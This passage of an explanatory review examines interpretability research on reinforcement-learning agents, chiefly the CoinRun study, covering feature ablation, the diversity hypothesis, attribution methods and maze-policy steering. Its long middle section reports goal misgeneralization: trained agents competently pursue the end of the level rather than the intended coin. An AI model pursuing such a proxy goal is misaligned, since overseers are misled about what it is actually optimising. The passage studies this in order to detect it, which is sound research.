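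An ablation also doesn't explain how a detector works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. She notices that the ones with display problems all have damaged video cards and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Similarly, the CoinRun edits don't show which pixels the early layers use to recognise a buzzsaw, or how the later layers turn that detection into a jump.

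### Could an edit improve the agent?

Both edits made the agent worse, and Hilton's team left open whether editing could make an agent better. A projection can only remove information. The agent lost track of a buzzsaw behind an enemy because it had no memory, and no change to the weights of layer 3a could add one.

Some other failures might be easier to fix. A small change to the formula would let researchers strengthen a feature as well as remove it:

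P = I − (1 − λ) vvᵀ / |v|²

The network is unchanged when λ is 1, loses the feature when λ is 0, and has the feature at double strength when λ is 2. Running the agent at several values of λ would show whether its ability to avoid buzzsaws declines gradually or drops suddenly, and whether strengthening the feature prevents any of the original 37 buzzsaw deaths. It might not, because training has already adjusted these weights to earn more reward, and a more sensitive agent might dodge things that aren't there.

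*Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a repair that went wrong in a Minecraft agent. The agent punched a villager for about three seconds before it looked up and started chopping logs. Removing an attention head that the researchers had identified did not affect whether the agent completed its task. They then let the agent attack only when it was highly certain of that action. It left the villager alone but could no longer do its task.

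## Does more varied training make a network's features easier to interpret?

All the detectors that Hilton's team displayed and edited came from layer 2b, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the other four convolutional layers. The team found interpretable features only in agents trained on many random levels. They suspected that the variety of levels had produced the interpretable object detectors. If so, agents should become easier to interpret as researchers train them on more varied tasks.

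### Why was only one layer readable?

CoinRun's level generator rearranges the same few kinds of object, and layer 2b is the layer that locates objects.

Earlier layers process small patterns of pixels, of which the game has only a handful. Their features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours that detect those patterns. Later layers can combine objects into situations, such as an enemy next to a gap, but the game's dynamics follow a few simple rules. The features in these layers seemed to mix several combinations of objects, and the team found them hard to decipher.

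The layers also differ in ways unrelated to variety. Going by the filter sizes, a unit in layer 2b depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, while a unit in layer 3a depends on one 42 pixels wide. The larger patch can easily hold a coin, a wall and an enemy at once, so units in layer 3a might respond to mixtures of them however varied the game was. Depth also matters, because the deeper network that the team started from had no single layer for objects, even though the game was the same. Network size may be another factor. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, notes that small image models have generally been harder to interpret than larger ones. The match between layer 2b and the level generator is suggestive, but it is only one example from one network.

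### The argument for the hypothesis

Hilton's team conjecture that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They call this the diversity hypothesis. Levels of abstraction include pixel patterns, objects and the dynamics of the game.

Hilton's team expect features to be interpretable only if they are general, rather than memorised from particular levels. Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels, and in one of them a patch of brown background always appears just before a jump. In that level, a detector for the patch is as useful as a buzzsaw detector. It means nothing in other levels, so a person who studies it will find no general concept behind it. An agent that rarely sees the same level twice gains nothing from such detectors and has to learn ones that work across levels.

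The "if" direction is weaker, and the team say they don't mean it strictly, because features must also be relevant to the task. If the game gave the sky a random colour in every level, the agent would still have no reason to detect that colour. The team claim that variety is very often enough in practice, because a lack of variety is usually what prevents a network from generalising.

Both directions therefore depend on generalisation, so we need to check first whether variety makes features general, and then whether general features are interpretable. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence for the first step. They studied agents on the Procgen games, including some trained with an algorithm that periodically trains the policy's inner layers to predict value as well. This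 extra training improved performance only when it used large, varied batches of play. They conclude that varied batches favour information that holds across levels, and that this information improves performance.

The second step, from features that generalize to features people can interpret, is harder to defend. A feature, such as a weighted mixture of box edges and falling speed, could work in every level and still not match any concept people have a word for. The coin feature is a mild example because it also responds to the character's speed.

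### Training on fewer levels

To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on fixed sets of levels instead of an unlimited supply. With only 100 levels, the features became much harder to interpret. The value function rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. An agent that has memorised this can predict its discounted reward without looking at hazards. The features used for this prediction focused on irrelevant background objects, which could have served as landmarks.

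The team then trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They tested every agent on 10,000 levels sampled from its training set and 10,000 sampled from all possible levels. Two researchers independently scored the 8 features found with the attribution display in each agent, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. They considered whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense.

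Each completion rate in the table is the average over the two agents, and each interpretability figure is the average of four scores, one for each combination of agent and researcher.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
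| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96.25% |

Every agent completed more than 99.3% of its own training levels, but what the agents with small training sets had learned worked only on those levels.

Interpretability rose most between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, average interpretability fell from 20% to 13%, although the agents became noticeably better at unseen levels. The fall is probably noise, because it comes mostly from a single score of 52.5% at 100 levels. The other three scores at 100 levels average 9%.

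### How reliable are the scores?

The two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. One scored that agent at 52.5%, and the other scored it at 8.75%. For one of the agents trained on 10,000 levels, the scores were 90% and 56.25%. Across all 14 agents, the researchers' scores differed by an average of 17 percentage points.

Disagreements of this size make any single score unreliable, but they are too small to explain the whole trend. The four scores at 1,000 levels were all 21.25% or lower, and those at 10,000 levels were all 53.75% or higher. Both researchers found features easier to interpret in the agents trained on more levels.

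A bias shared by both researchers is a more serious concern, because averaging would not remove it. Hilton's team point out that the blinding was imperfect because the display included a graph of the value function, and a smooth graph is a sign that the agent has memorised its levels. A researcher who noticed a smooth graph could guess that the training set was small and, if they expected the hypothesis to be true, might unintentionally give lower scores.

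The scoring was also tedious, and the team stopped once they thought the trend was clear. This introduces a selection bias, since they may have stopped when chance made the trend look clearer than it is. They describe the scoring as subjective and noisy, the results as "primarily illustrative", and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

The scale is somewhat unclear. The published scores go up in steps of 1.25%, but marking each of 8 features as pass or fail would produce only multiples of 12.5%. The researchers must have given partial credit or averaged several rounds of scoring, so a score of 50% could mean that half the features were perfectly clear or that all of them were half clear.

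### Variety, generalisation or sensible-looking play?

Even if the trend is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Varied levels might directly make features more interpretable. They might instead help only by making the agent generalise better, in which case other ways of improving generalisation should also make features more interpretable. Or the researchers might have given higher scores to features that suit sensible play, whether or not they understood those features better.

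The experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of generalisation, because the two rose together. The seven settings rank in the same order by number of training levels as by success on unseen levels, so interpretability has the same rank correlation with both, about 0.86. If interpretability depended on generalisation rather than variety, then in each pair of agents trained on the same number of levels, the one that did better on unseen levels should usually have the more interpretable features. By the average of the two researchers' scores, this was true in only three of the seven pairs. But the agents in each pair performed so similarly, and the scores were so noisy, that this is hardly evidence against that explanation.

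A better test would improve generalisation without adding levels. Garcin and colleagues found that data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, raised scores on unseen Procgen levels. Suppose augmentation allowed an agent trained on 1,000 CoinRun levels to complete 90% of unseen levels instead of 74%. If its share of interpretable features also rose from 14% to about 35%, matching agents trained on 3,000 levels, that would suggest better generalisation makes features more interpretable. If the share stayed near 14%, the number of levels would seem to affect interpretability in some other way.

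The scoring rules support the third explanation. The researchers marked a feature down if its effect on the value function didn't make sense, and their example was a background object that matters. But a background object can matter a great deal to an agent that has memorised its levels. A feature that always fires on one particular hill, and raises the value because the coin is 30 steps beyond it, is easy to explain but could still get a low score under these rules. The scores therefore measure partly how well people can understand a feature and partly whether the agent uses the same cues as a person. Training on more levels would probably make the agent's cues more like a person's, even if it didn't make the features easier to understand.

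Choosing the 8 features by attribution to the value function may make this worse, because memorised details are more useful for the value function than for the policy. Expected reward depends on how much of the level remains, while the right action often depends only on what is nearby. When Garcin and colleagues gave the policy and the value function separate networks, the value function's inner layers held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's layers did, and the policy's layers held 20% less. Features chosen for their effect on the policy might have been easier to interpret in agents trained on few levels.

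*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a test that doesn't require anyone to judge whether a feature makes sense. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image network and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Each question has a correct answer, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The same test would work with frames from CoinRun, and participants would do well on the hill detector. If they still scored poorly on features from agents trained on few levels, those features would be harder to understand.

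An untrained agent would make another useful comparison. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared how interpretable single neurons and clusters of activity are in an image network. The difference existed before training, when the weights were random. Training mainly changed what the features represented, from low-level properties such as colour to image labels. Some of the apparent order in a network's features can therefore come from the images and the method of analysis. Hilton's team don't report scores for an untrained CoinRun agent, so we don't know whether 14% is better than random weights would achieve.

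### The trouble with visual variety

The hypothesis also predicts that more varied graphics in the game will make low-level features, such as pixel patterns, easier to interpret. But when the team retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites and noisy images, the synthesised visualizations of these features didn't improve.

One of two lessons Hilton's team draw from this is that variety may matter only to the extent that the task requires the network to use it, so random sprites would add nothing if the network could still rely on pixel shortcuts. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If features stay unreadable after researchers add variety, defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that the task didn't require the network to use it. Researchers could rule out that reply only by measuring what the task requires before they look at the features.

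Synthesised images failed even for layer 2b, where the objects do vary. This complicates the claim that each level of abstraction has its own features and its own variety, because a lack of variety in pixel patterns seems to harm interpretation at higher levels too. But the team suggest that the fault may lie in passing gradients back through the early layers. If so, the failure is better evidence about gradient-based visualization than about the features in layer 2b.

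### Reactions and later evidence

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter covered the study soon after it came out, with commentary by a contributor who signs as Robert. Robert thought that none of the methods was especially new, and that the study's contribution was to combine them in one interface and use it at length. He found the diversity hypothesis plausible in the abstract and connected it with shortcut learning, in which a network solves a task through an easy cue that people wouldn't rely on. If a task offers no shortcuts, the network is more likely to need the features a person would use. He also saw support in image recognition, where harder tasks tend to produce better internal features, and networks that resist adversarial examples are more interpretable. But he doubted that anyone could easily verify the hypothesis elsewhere without a way to measure interpretability.

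Zimmermann and colleagues have since measured how easily people can interpret units in nine image networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. They found little difference between the networks. Pretraining on 400 million images instead of 1 million didn't make units easier to interpret overall, and neither did higher accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. With real images as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the networks. The network that resists adversarial examples was easier to interpret than its ordinary counterpart, as Robert would expect, but mainly when participants saw synthesised images.

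This is evidence against the idea that more variety always helps, but it doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis, which only requires training data to be varied enough. A million photographs may already be varied enough, just as CoinRun scores stopped rising after 30,000 levels. In the two networks pretrained on 400 million images, later layers were more interpretable than earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same designs with the smaller dataset. That fits the hypothesis rather well, since a larger collection presumably adds more new objects and scenes than new edges and textures. However, the two networks also learned from captions instead of class labels, which could equally explain the difference.

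An experiment on CoinRun itself more directly challenges the claim that varied training is enough to make features interpretable. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the game's reward, which was 10 for reaching the coin, from two consecutive images. The training data was about a million steps from 9,925 episodes. The two main networks had squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on held-out steps, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. They had trained on many different layouts and predicted the reward well, but Filan found no clear picture of what they were computing.

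Filan first synthesised images to maximise the predicted reward. The images showed high-contrast shapes that turned from pink to cyan, and the predictions for them averaged about 700. Images of random noise also got high predictions, averaging 7 to 70 depending on the network and on whether the two images were the same. Filan then edited real images so that the character jumped up to a coin above it. The correct prediction was still 10, but the networks' predictions averaged 0.15 and 0.3. Finally, Filan trained simple probes to read the distance between the character and the coin from the hidden layers. Even when both were on screen, the best probe's error was about half that of always guessing the average distance.

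These results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, but two things weaken the comparison. First, synthesised images also failed on the agent that Hilton's team studied, whose features became readable only in patches from real games. Filan's networks might have contained coin detectors that such patches would have revealed. Second, the levels vary in only some respects. The character never has to jump up to a floating coin in ordinary play, so training does little to teach a network a rule that covers this case. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that Filan tested the networks on a case where their training lacked variety.

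A later CoinRun study, Pandev's *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), doesn't test the hypothesis because all its agents had the same number of training levels. Pandev trained five kinds of agent for 1 million steps on 10 levels each, a tenth of the smallest training set that Hilton's team tried. Pandev reports that an agent rewarded for curiosity came to focus on platform edges and collectibles, while the heatmaps of a DQN agent remained diffuse. This focus after training on so few levels doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because an agent that has memorised a level could also focus on its platform edges. Pandev reports no test on unseen levels, so the heatmaps don't show whether the features are general. The measures of how well the agents organise information come from a separate network trained on the frames each agent collected,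 so they may reflect where the agents went more than what they had learned to detect.

Any future test will also need a sound measure of generalisation. Researchers often use the generalisation gap, the score on training levels minus the score on unseen ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows that this gap can be misleading. After 8 million training steps on 200 levels, agents in the Procgen version of CoinRun averaged only 5.72 on unseen levels, where reaching the coin earns 10 and random button-pressing averaged 3.28. Their generalisation gap was nevertheless only 0.02. When the same agents always took their most probable action instead of sampling from their action probabilities, their average fell to 3.57, which Keshari could not distinguish from random play.

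Hilton's team avoided the main problem by directly reporting success on unseen levels, for agents that had all mastered their training levels. They did not report how often random play succeeds. If that rate were also about 33% in their version of the game, an agent that completes 63% of unseen levels would have closed only 45% of the gap between random play and a perfect score. The agents trained on 100 levels would then have generalised less than their completion rate suggests, which fits with how few of their features the researchers could interpret.

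## Why did the agent ignore a coin that attribution marked as good news?

In every ordinary CoinRun level the coin lies at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level earn the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these behaviors by placing the coin at a random reachable spot. Their agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they headed for the end of the level and got the coin only if they happened to bump into it.

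The researchers had trained these agents themselves, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of the game. They also ran the model that Hilton's team had published. It usually ran past the coin too, but they don't report how often. The detailed measurements therefore come from similar agents, not from the one whose features Hilton's team had labelled.

### Competent play towards the wrong goal

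This kind of failure is now called goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Let R be the intended reward, for reaching the coin, and R′ a substitute reward, for reaching the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, give a definition that amounts to this:

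ordinary levels: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

altered levels: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

Here π is the agent's policy, and π(R) is the policy that maximizes R. In ordinary levels the agent's behaviour fits both rewards, so we can't tell from its score or its play which reward describes it better.

Koch's team use the word "goal" in a fairly weak sense. They ascribe a goal to an agent if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the goal anywhere. In the 2022 version of their paper, they try out a stricter definition, which compares two explanations of a path: an agent heading for some destination, or a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a path that mostly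 wandered at random. They didn't apply the calculation to CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, because otherwise it just lacks the skill. They count an agent as capable if a little further training would make it do the task well.

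CoinRun agents probably meet this requirement. Armstrong's group first trained an agent on ordinary levels. Their algorithm then used images from 50 altered levels, without any rewards, to produce two reward functions that fitted the original training. One corresponded to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin reward, the agent trained on it for 100,000 more steps, compared with the 200 million the group's standard agent had needed to learn the game. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of altered levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent, and turned back for a coin it had passed.

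An agent that scores low on altered levels may have the wrong goal, or it may just be playing badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two with a second score that isn't used in training. In one of its maze tasks, a mouse should find cheese, and the second score records whether the mouse reaches the corner. Koch's team made a similar distinction in CoinRun by counting levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin.

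### The coin's attribution mostly disappeared

Koch's team then applied the tools from "Understanding RL Vision" to the agent's play on the altered levels. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution to the value function.

They also repeated the search for features. The original analysis had found one feature that clearly detected coins. This time, several features had many coins among their example patches, but some of these also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. No feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way.

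A plain graph of the value function over one episode was clearer. The value may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the wall at the far right.

Hilton agreed in an online reply that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also questioned what the attribution results meant.

One problem was that the altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the grey velocity squares that the published model was trained with. This could matter for the coin because the model's coin feature also responds to the character's speed, as shown in one of those squares. Hilton pointed out that the released files include models for both versions, so researchers could check how much the mismatch matters. The mismatch can't be the main reason the agent ignored the coin, because Koch's own agents were trained on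 the Procgen version and ignored it too.

Hilton also questioned how Koch's team chose the features, because they ran NMF on frames from the altered levels. If the coin channel ranked second by total attribution in ordinary levels but sixth in altered ones, a search for four features would probably leave it out, even though the coin still had some effect. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then calculating their attribution on the altered ones.

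Even with the same features, a fall in attribution could have two causes. An activation's share of the value is its strength multiplied by the average gradient along the path from zero, so a weaker response and a weaker influence can look identical. With invented numbers:

| Case | Coin activation | Average gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| Altered level, weaker detection | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
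| Altered level, weaker use | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

If detection is weaker, the early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place. If use is weaker, the early layers respond as before, but the later layers use the signal less. Hilton expected a mixture of both. Recording the coin channel's activation on both kinds of level would show how much each contributes, but Koch's team don't report doing so.

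### Testing the value function and the policy separately

In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues relied more on experiments with an agent they had trained themselves. They compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

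On average, this agent's value function didn't respond to the coin even at the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. An unfamiliar location therefore can't fully explain the lack of response. The averages could still hide a small effect, or one that occurs only in certain scenes.

The researchers also mapped how sensitive the value was to each pixel. They ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value, as they had for Hilton's team. The end wall stood out in both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin stood out only occasionally. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more, but that the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin.

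So for this agent, attribution on ordinary levels did contain a warning. The display that Hilton's team built for their own agent was less likely to contain one. None of its four features was a wall, although the longer list of 16 features, chosen by activation, included a "long left-facing wall". Perhaps their agent's value function depended less on walls, or perhaps walls had a moderate influence that was too small to place them among the four.

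To test the policy, Koch's team replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the character could pass through. If the policy were seeking the places the value function rated highest, the character would stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of passing straight through is very likely above 97%.

In a typical episode, the value peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin normally lies, and the character kept moving right as the value fell. The researchers describe the policy's goal as "move right" and the value function's as "move to the wall", neither of which is the intended goal of reaching the coin.

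The value function's output is a forecast, so it is a stretch to say that it has a goal. In ordinary levels, a wall at the far right does mean that success is close. The space beyond the wall is unlike anything in training, so the lower values there may not mean much either. The evidence about the policy is stronger because it comes from where the character went.

### Did the coin attract the agent at all?

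An agent that runs right will touch many coins by accident, so researchers need a comparison to tell whether coins attract it. Armstrong's group ran a standard agent on 50,000 altered levels, where it collected 59.13% of the coins. Their baseline, which chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together, collected 55.50%.

The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. But the baseline can't avoid hazards, so the trained agent may have found more coins simply because it survived longer and got stuck less often. Armstrong and colleagues think this is the likely reason. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with an uncollected coin behind it.

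A better comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it hidden, as Shah's group did when they repeated the CoinRun experiment at DeepMind. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent's average reward was nearly the same either way, which suggests that it was finding coins by accident. Any attraction to the coin was too weak to change its score noticeably.

### A few exceptions during training made a large difference

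Koch's team also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. Agents trained at 2% ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as those trained at 0%. But they died or got stuck somewhat more often, and the researchers don't explain why.

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, rather than always at the very end, learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

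A simplified value function helps to explain why rare exceptions matter so much. Suppose the network's forecast is c if it sees a coin, w if it sees the end wall, and c + w if it sees both. In ordinary levels both are visible and the right forecast is 1, so the squared error is (1 − c − w)². Now suppose that a fraction p of the images show only one of them. Half of these show a coin alone, and the right forecast is 1. The other half show the wall alone, with the coin already missed, and the right forecast is 0. The average error is

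(1 − p)(1 − c − w)² + (p/2)(1 − c)² + (p/2)w²

If p is 0, a network that relies entirely on the wall (c = 0, w = 1) has no error, and neither does one that relies entirely on the coin. If p is 0.02, the wall network has an error of 0.02, and only the coin network has none. Any c and w that add up to 1 fit the other 98% of images equally well, so even a small, rare error can move the network from relying on the wall to relying on the coin.

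This example is far simpler than a real network and covers only the forecast, not the choice of actions, but it shows why training on more levels of the same kind wouldn't help. Hilton's team trained the agent on about 20 million levels with varied layouts, and the coin was at the end of every one.

### Why training didn't make the agent seek the coin

Correlated cues may explain the value function's part in the problem. The coin and the long wall usually appear together in ordinary levels, so training there does little to determine how much value the function assigns to each. The visibility test suggests that the value function in Koch's agent relied almost entirely on the wall or some other sign of the level's end.

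An agent's training history may influence which cue it follows. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a small maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. If the second training object shared a feature with the first, such as its shape, agents valued that feature more. Because that cue already worked, they valued the new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

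Something similar could happen in CoinRun. Moving right probably starts to increase reward before the network can recognise a coin, so a coin detector would add little. This is speculative, because Brown and Young's agents learned in two separate stages and CoinRun agents learn in one. It is also hard to predict from the type of cue which one an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually counted for more than colour. But when Koch's team trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star.

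Another explanation is that the policy didn't need to detect the coin. When the coin comes into view in an ordinary level, the best action is usually to keep going right, which the agent would have done anyway. Recognising the coin can therefore make the value function's estimate more accurate without improving the agent's actions. Detecting hazards helps both the value function and the policy, because the agent has to jump over them. This fits the editing experiments, in which removing a hazard feature made the agent die far more often.

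Predicting value and choosing an action can require different information. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The value depends on how many parts are left, while the right action depends on whether the current part is faulty. The most compact description that suffices for predicting value may therefore not be enough to choose an action. When they gave the policy and the value function separate networks in the Procgen games, the policy's inner layers held 23% more information about the action the agent had just taken than a shared network's did, and the value function's held 48% less.

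In the published CoinRun model, the policy and value function share every layer except the last, so Garcin's measurements don't show that the two use different information in this model. But the last layer has separate weights for each, so a coin signal could strongly affect the value and barely affect the choice of action.

The network may also fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. When the published agent hallucinated a coin, the yellow-brown shape it apparently mistook for one was next to a wall. A detector that partly depends on a nearby wall would respond less to a coin in the middle of a level. That would explain why the coin's attribution faded and why its example patches became mixed with other objects.

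These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for different evidence. Changed detection may explain much of the lost attribution in the published agent, but not why a coin in its usual place made no difference to the value function of Koch's agent. The policy didn't need the coin, and this best explains the behaviour because it applies to all these agents, whatever their value functions had learned.

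### Would attribution to the policy have given a warning?

Attribution on ordinary levels can show how much the coin detector contributed to the forecast in a particular image, but not what the agent would do if the coin were away from the end of the level, because no ordinary level separates the two. It was fair to call the coin "good news" because it was a sign that success was near, but that was no reason to expect the agent to go out of its way to get one. Hilton and colleagues warned that visualizations based on real images may fail to separate the causes of a behaviour from things that merely correlate with them.

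Attribution to the policy would have been closer to the question. The same method works for any output, including the score for moving right, but that score is hard to interpret alone. The action probabilities depend only on differences between scores:

P(right) / P(left) = e^(s_right − s_left)

If a coin adds 0.5 to all nine action scores, it has positive attribution to "right" but no effect on the agent's choice. A researcher should therefore calculate attribution to the difference between the "right" and "left" scores, s_right − s_left.

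Even this could mislead, because the shares only explain how the output differs from its baseline. Suppose the logit for moving right exceeds the logit for moving left by 2.0 when layer 2b outputs nothing, and by 2.1 in a frame with a coin. The agent is 7.4 times as likely to move right as left at the baseline, and 8.2 times as likely in the frame. The shares add up to 0.1. If all of that goes to the coin, the display will show the coin as the only reason for moving right, although the agent would probably have gone right without it. A fixed tendency to move right doesn't depend on any object, so it would be part of the baseline and wouldn't appear in the coloured overlays.

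If the coin had shown no attribution to the difference between moving right and moving left, that would have been a useful warning. Policy attribution could have exposed the problem or made the agent look more sensible than it was, depending on how the network produced its preference for moving right.

Something like the misleading case has occurred in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are almost perfectly correlated. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained on the game with PPO. The agents scored well, and importance maps, which show what influenced their actions, suggested sensible reasons for those actions. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents failed even to catch the ball, because they had been using the opponent's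 paddle to judge where it was. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an importance map shows that an object matters but not why.

The maps marked the opponent as important, which was useful for deciding what to test, and a suspicious viewer could then have hidden the opponent to see what happened. The maps couldn't replace that test, but *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same case, goes too far in calling such shortcuts "undetectable".

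The equivalent test in CoinRun would be to erase the coin from images of ordinary levels, leave the wall in place, and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. This needs no retraining or new level generator. If the probabilities stayed the same, the coin would not be guiding the agent at that point. If they changed, researchers would still have to test the coin in other positions, because an agent that responds to a coin beside the end wall might not respond to one elsewhere.

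## What have later methods found in similar agents that this study could not?

The coin feature looked convincing in ordinary levels, yet the agent ran past coins that were not in their usual place. Hilton's team had measured what raised the agent's forecast of future reward, which doesn't show what the agent was heading for. They could interpret only one of its five convolutional layers. The agent also had no memory, so they never had to explain a plan that lasts for many steps. Later researchers have worked on all of these problems, mostly with other agents.

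### What is the policy heading for?

The agent most similar to the CoinRun agent plays a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Koch's team trained it with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for the part of the network that makes the agent go to the cheese.

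The researchers began with the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient planner would ignore straight-line distance, but this agent seems to favour cheese that looks close on the screen.

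The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, about ten times as many as the CoinRun agent. Roughly halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations, the same number as in CoinRun's layer 2b. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

So far this resembles the discovery of the coin feature, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the policy uses the information. The researchers settled that by swapping activations between mazes:

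1. Run the network on maze B and record the activations of the 11 channels.
2. Run it on maze A, but replace those channels' activations with the ones from maze B.
3. Check whether the most probable action at the fork in maze A has changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the places differ, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the top action changed in 40% of cases when the places differed and in 11% when they matched.

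The 40% is a larger effect than it seems, because the new position often lies along the same branch of the maze, so the old action is still right, and because the agent ignores some cheese anyway. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

Swapping is a stronger test than the deletion Hilton's team used for buzzsaws, because the researcher must predict a specific new behaviour, not just a loss of skill.

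Mini's team then tried writing a false cheese position into the network by setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work everywhere, and places far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

To measure this, they took the probability of the correct action at each of the n steps to a target and calculated the geometric mean:

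(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, this score averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These are scores per step, not success rates. At a steady 0.647, the chance of walking ten steps without a wrong move is about 1.3%, and at 0.695 it is about 2.6%, though the mouse can still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of steering towards cheese, much as the edited CoinRun agent had other ways of avoiding buzzsaws.

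In another experiment, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of whole-layer activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it made no difference, perhaps because the network had already registered the cheese. A similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner when added but did not keep it away when subtracted. A vector that clearly influences behaviour may therefore do so only when added or only when subtracted.

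This work shows how to test whether a policy uses an object's position, but not how the network weighs the cheese against the corner. An experimenter could run the same test on CoinRun by copying the coin channel's activations from a frame where the coin lies behind the character into a frame with no coin. If the action probabilities didn't change, the policy would not be using the signal even when the detector is fully active. The experimenter should copy only the positions around the coin, because the same channel also responds to the character's speed in the top left corner.

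### How does an agent carry out a plan?

A network with memory is harder to study than the CoinRun agent because its actions may depend on something it computed several steps earlier. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains in unusual detail how one such network plans.

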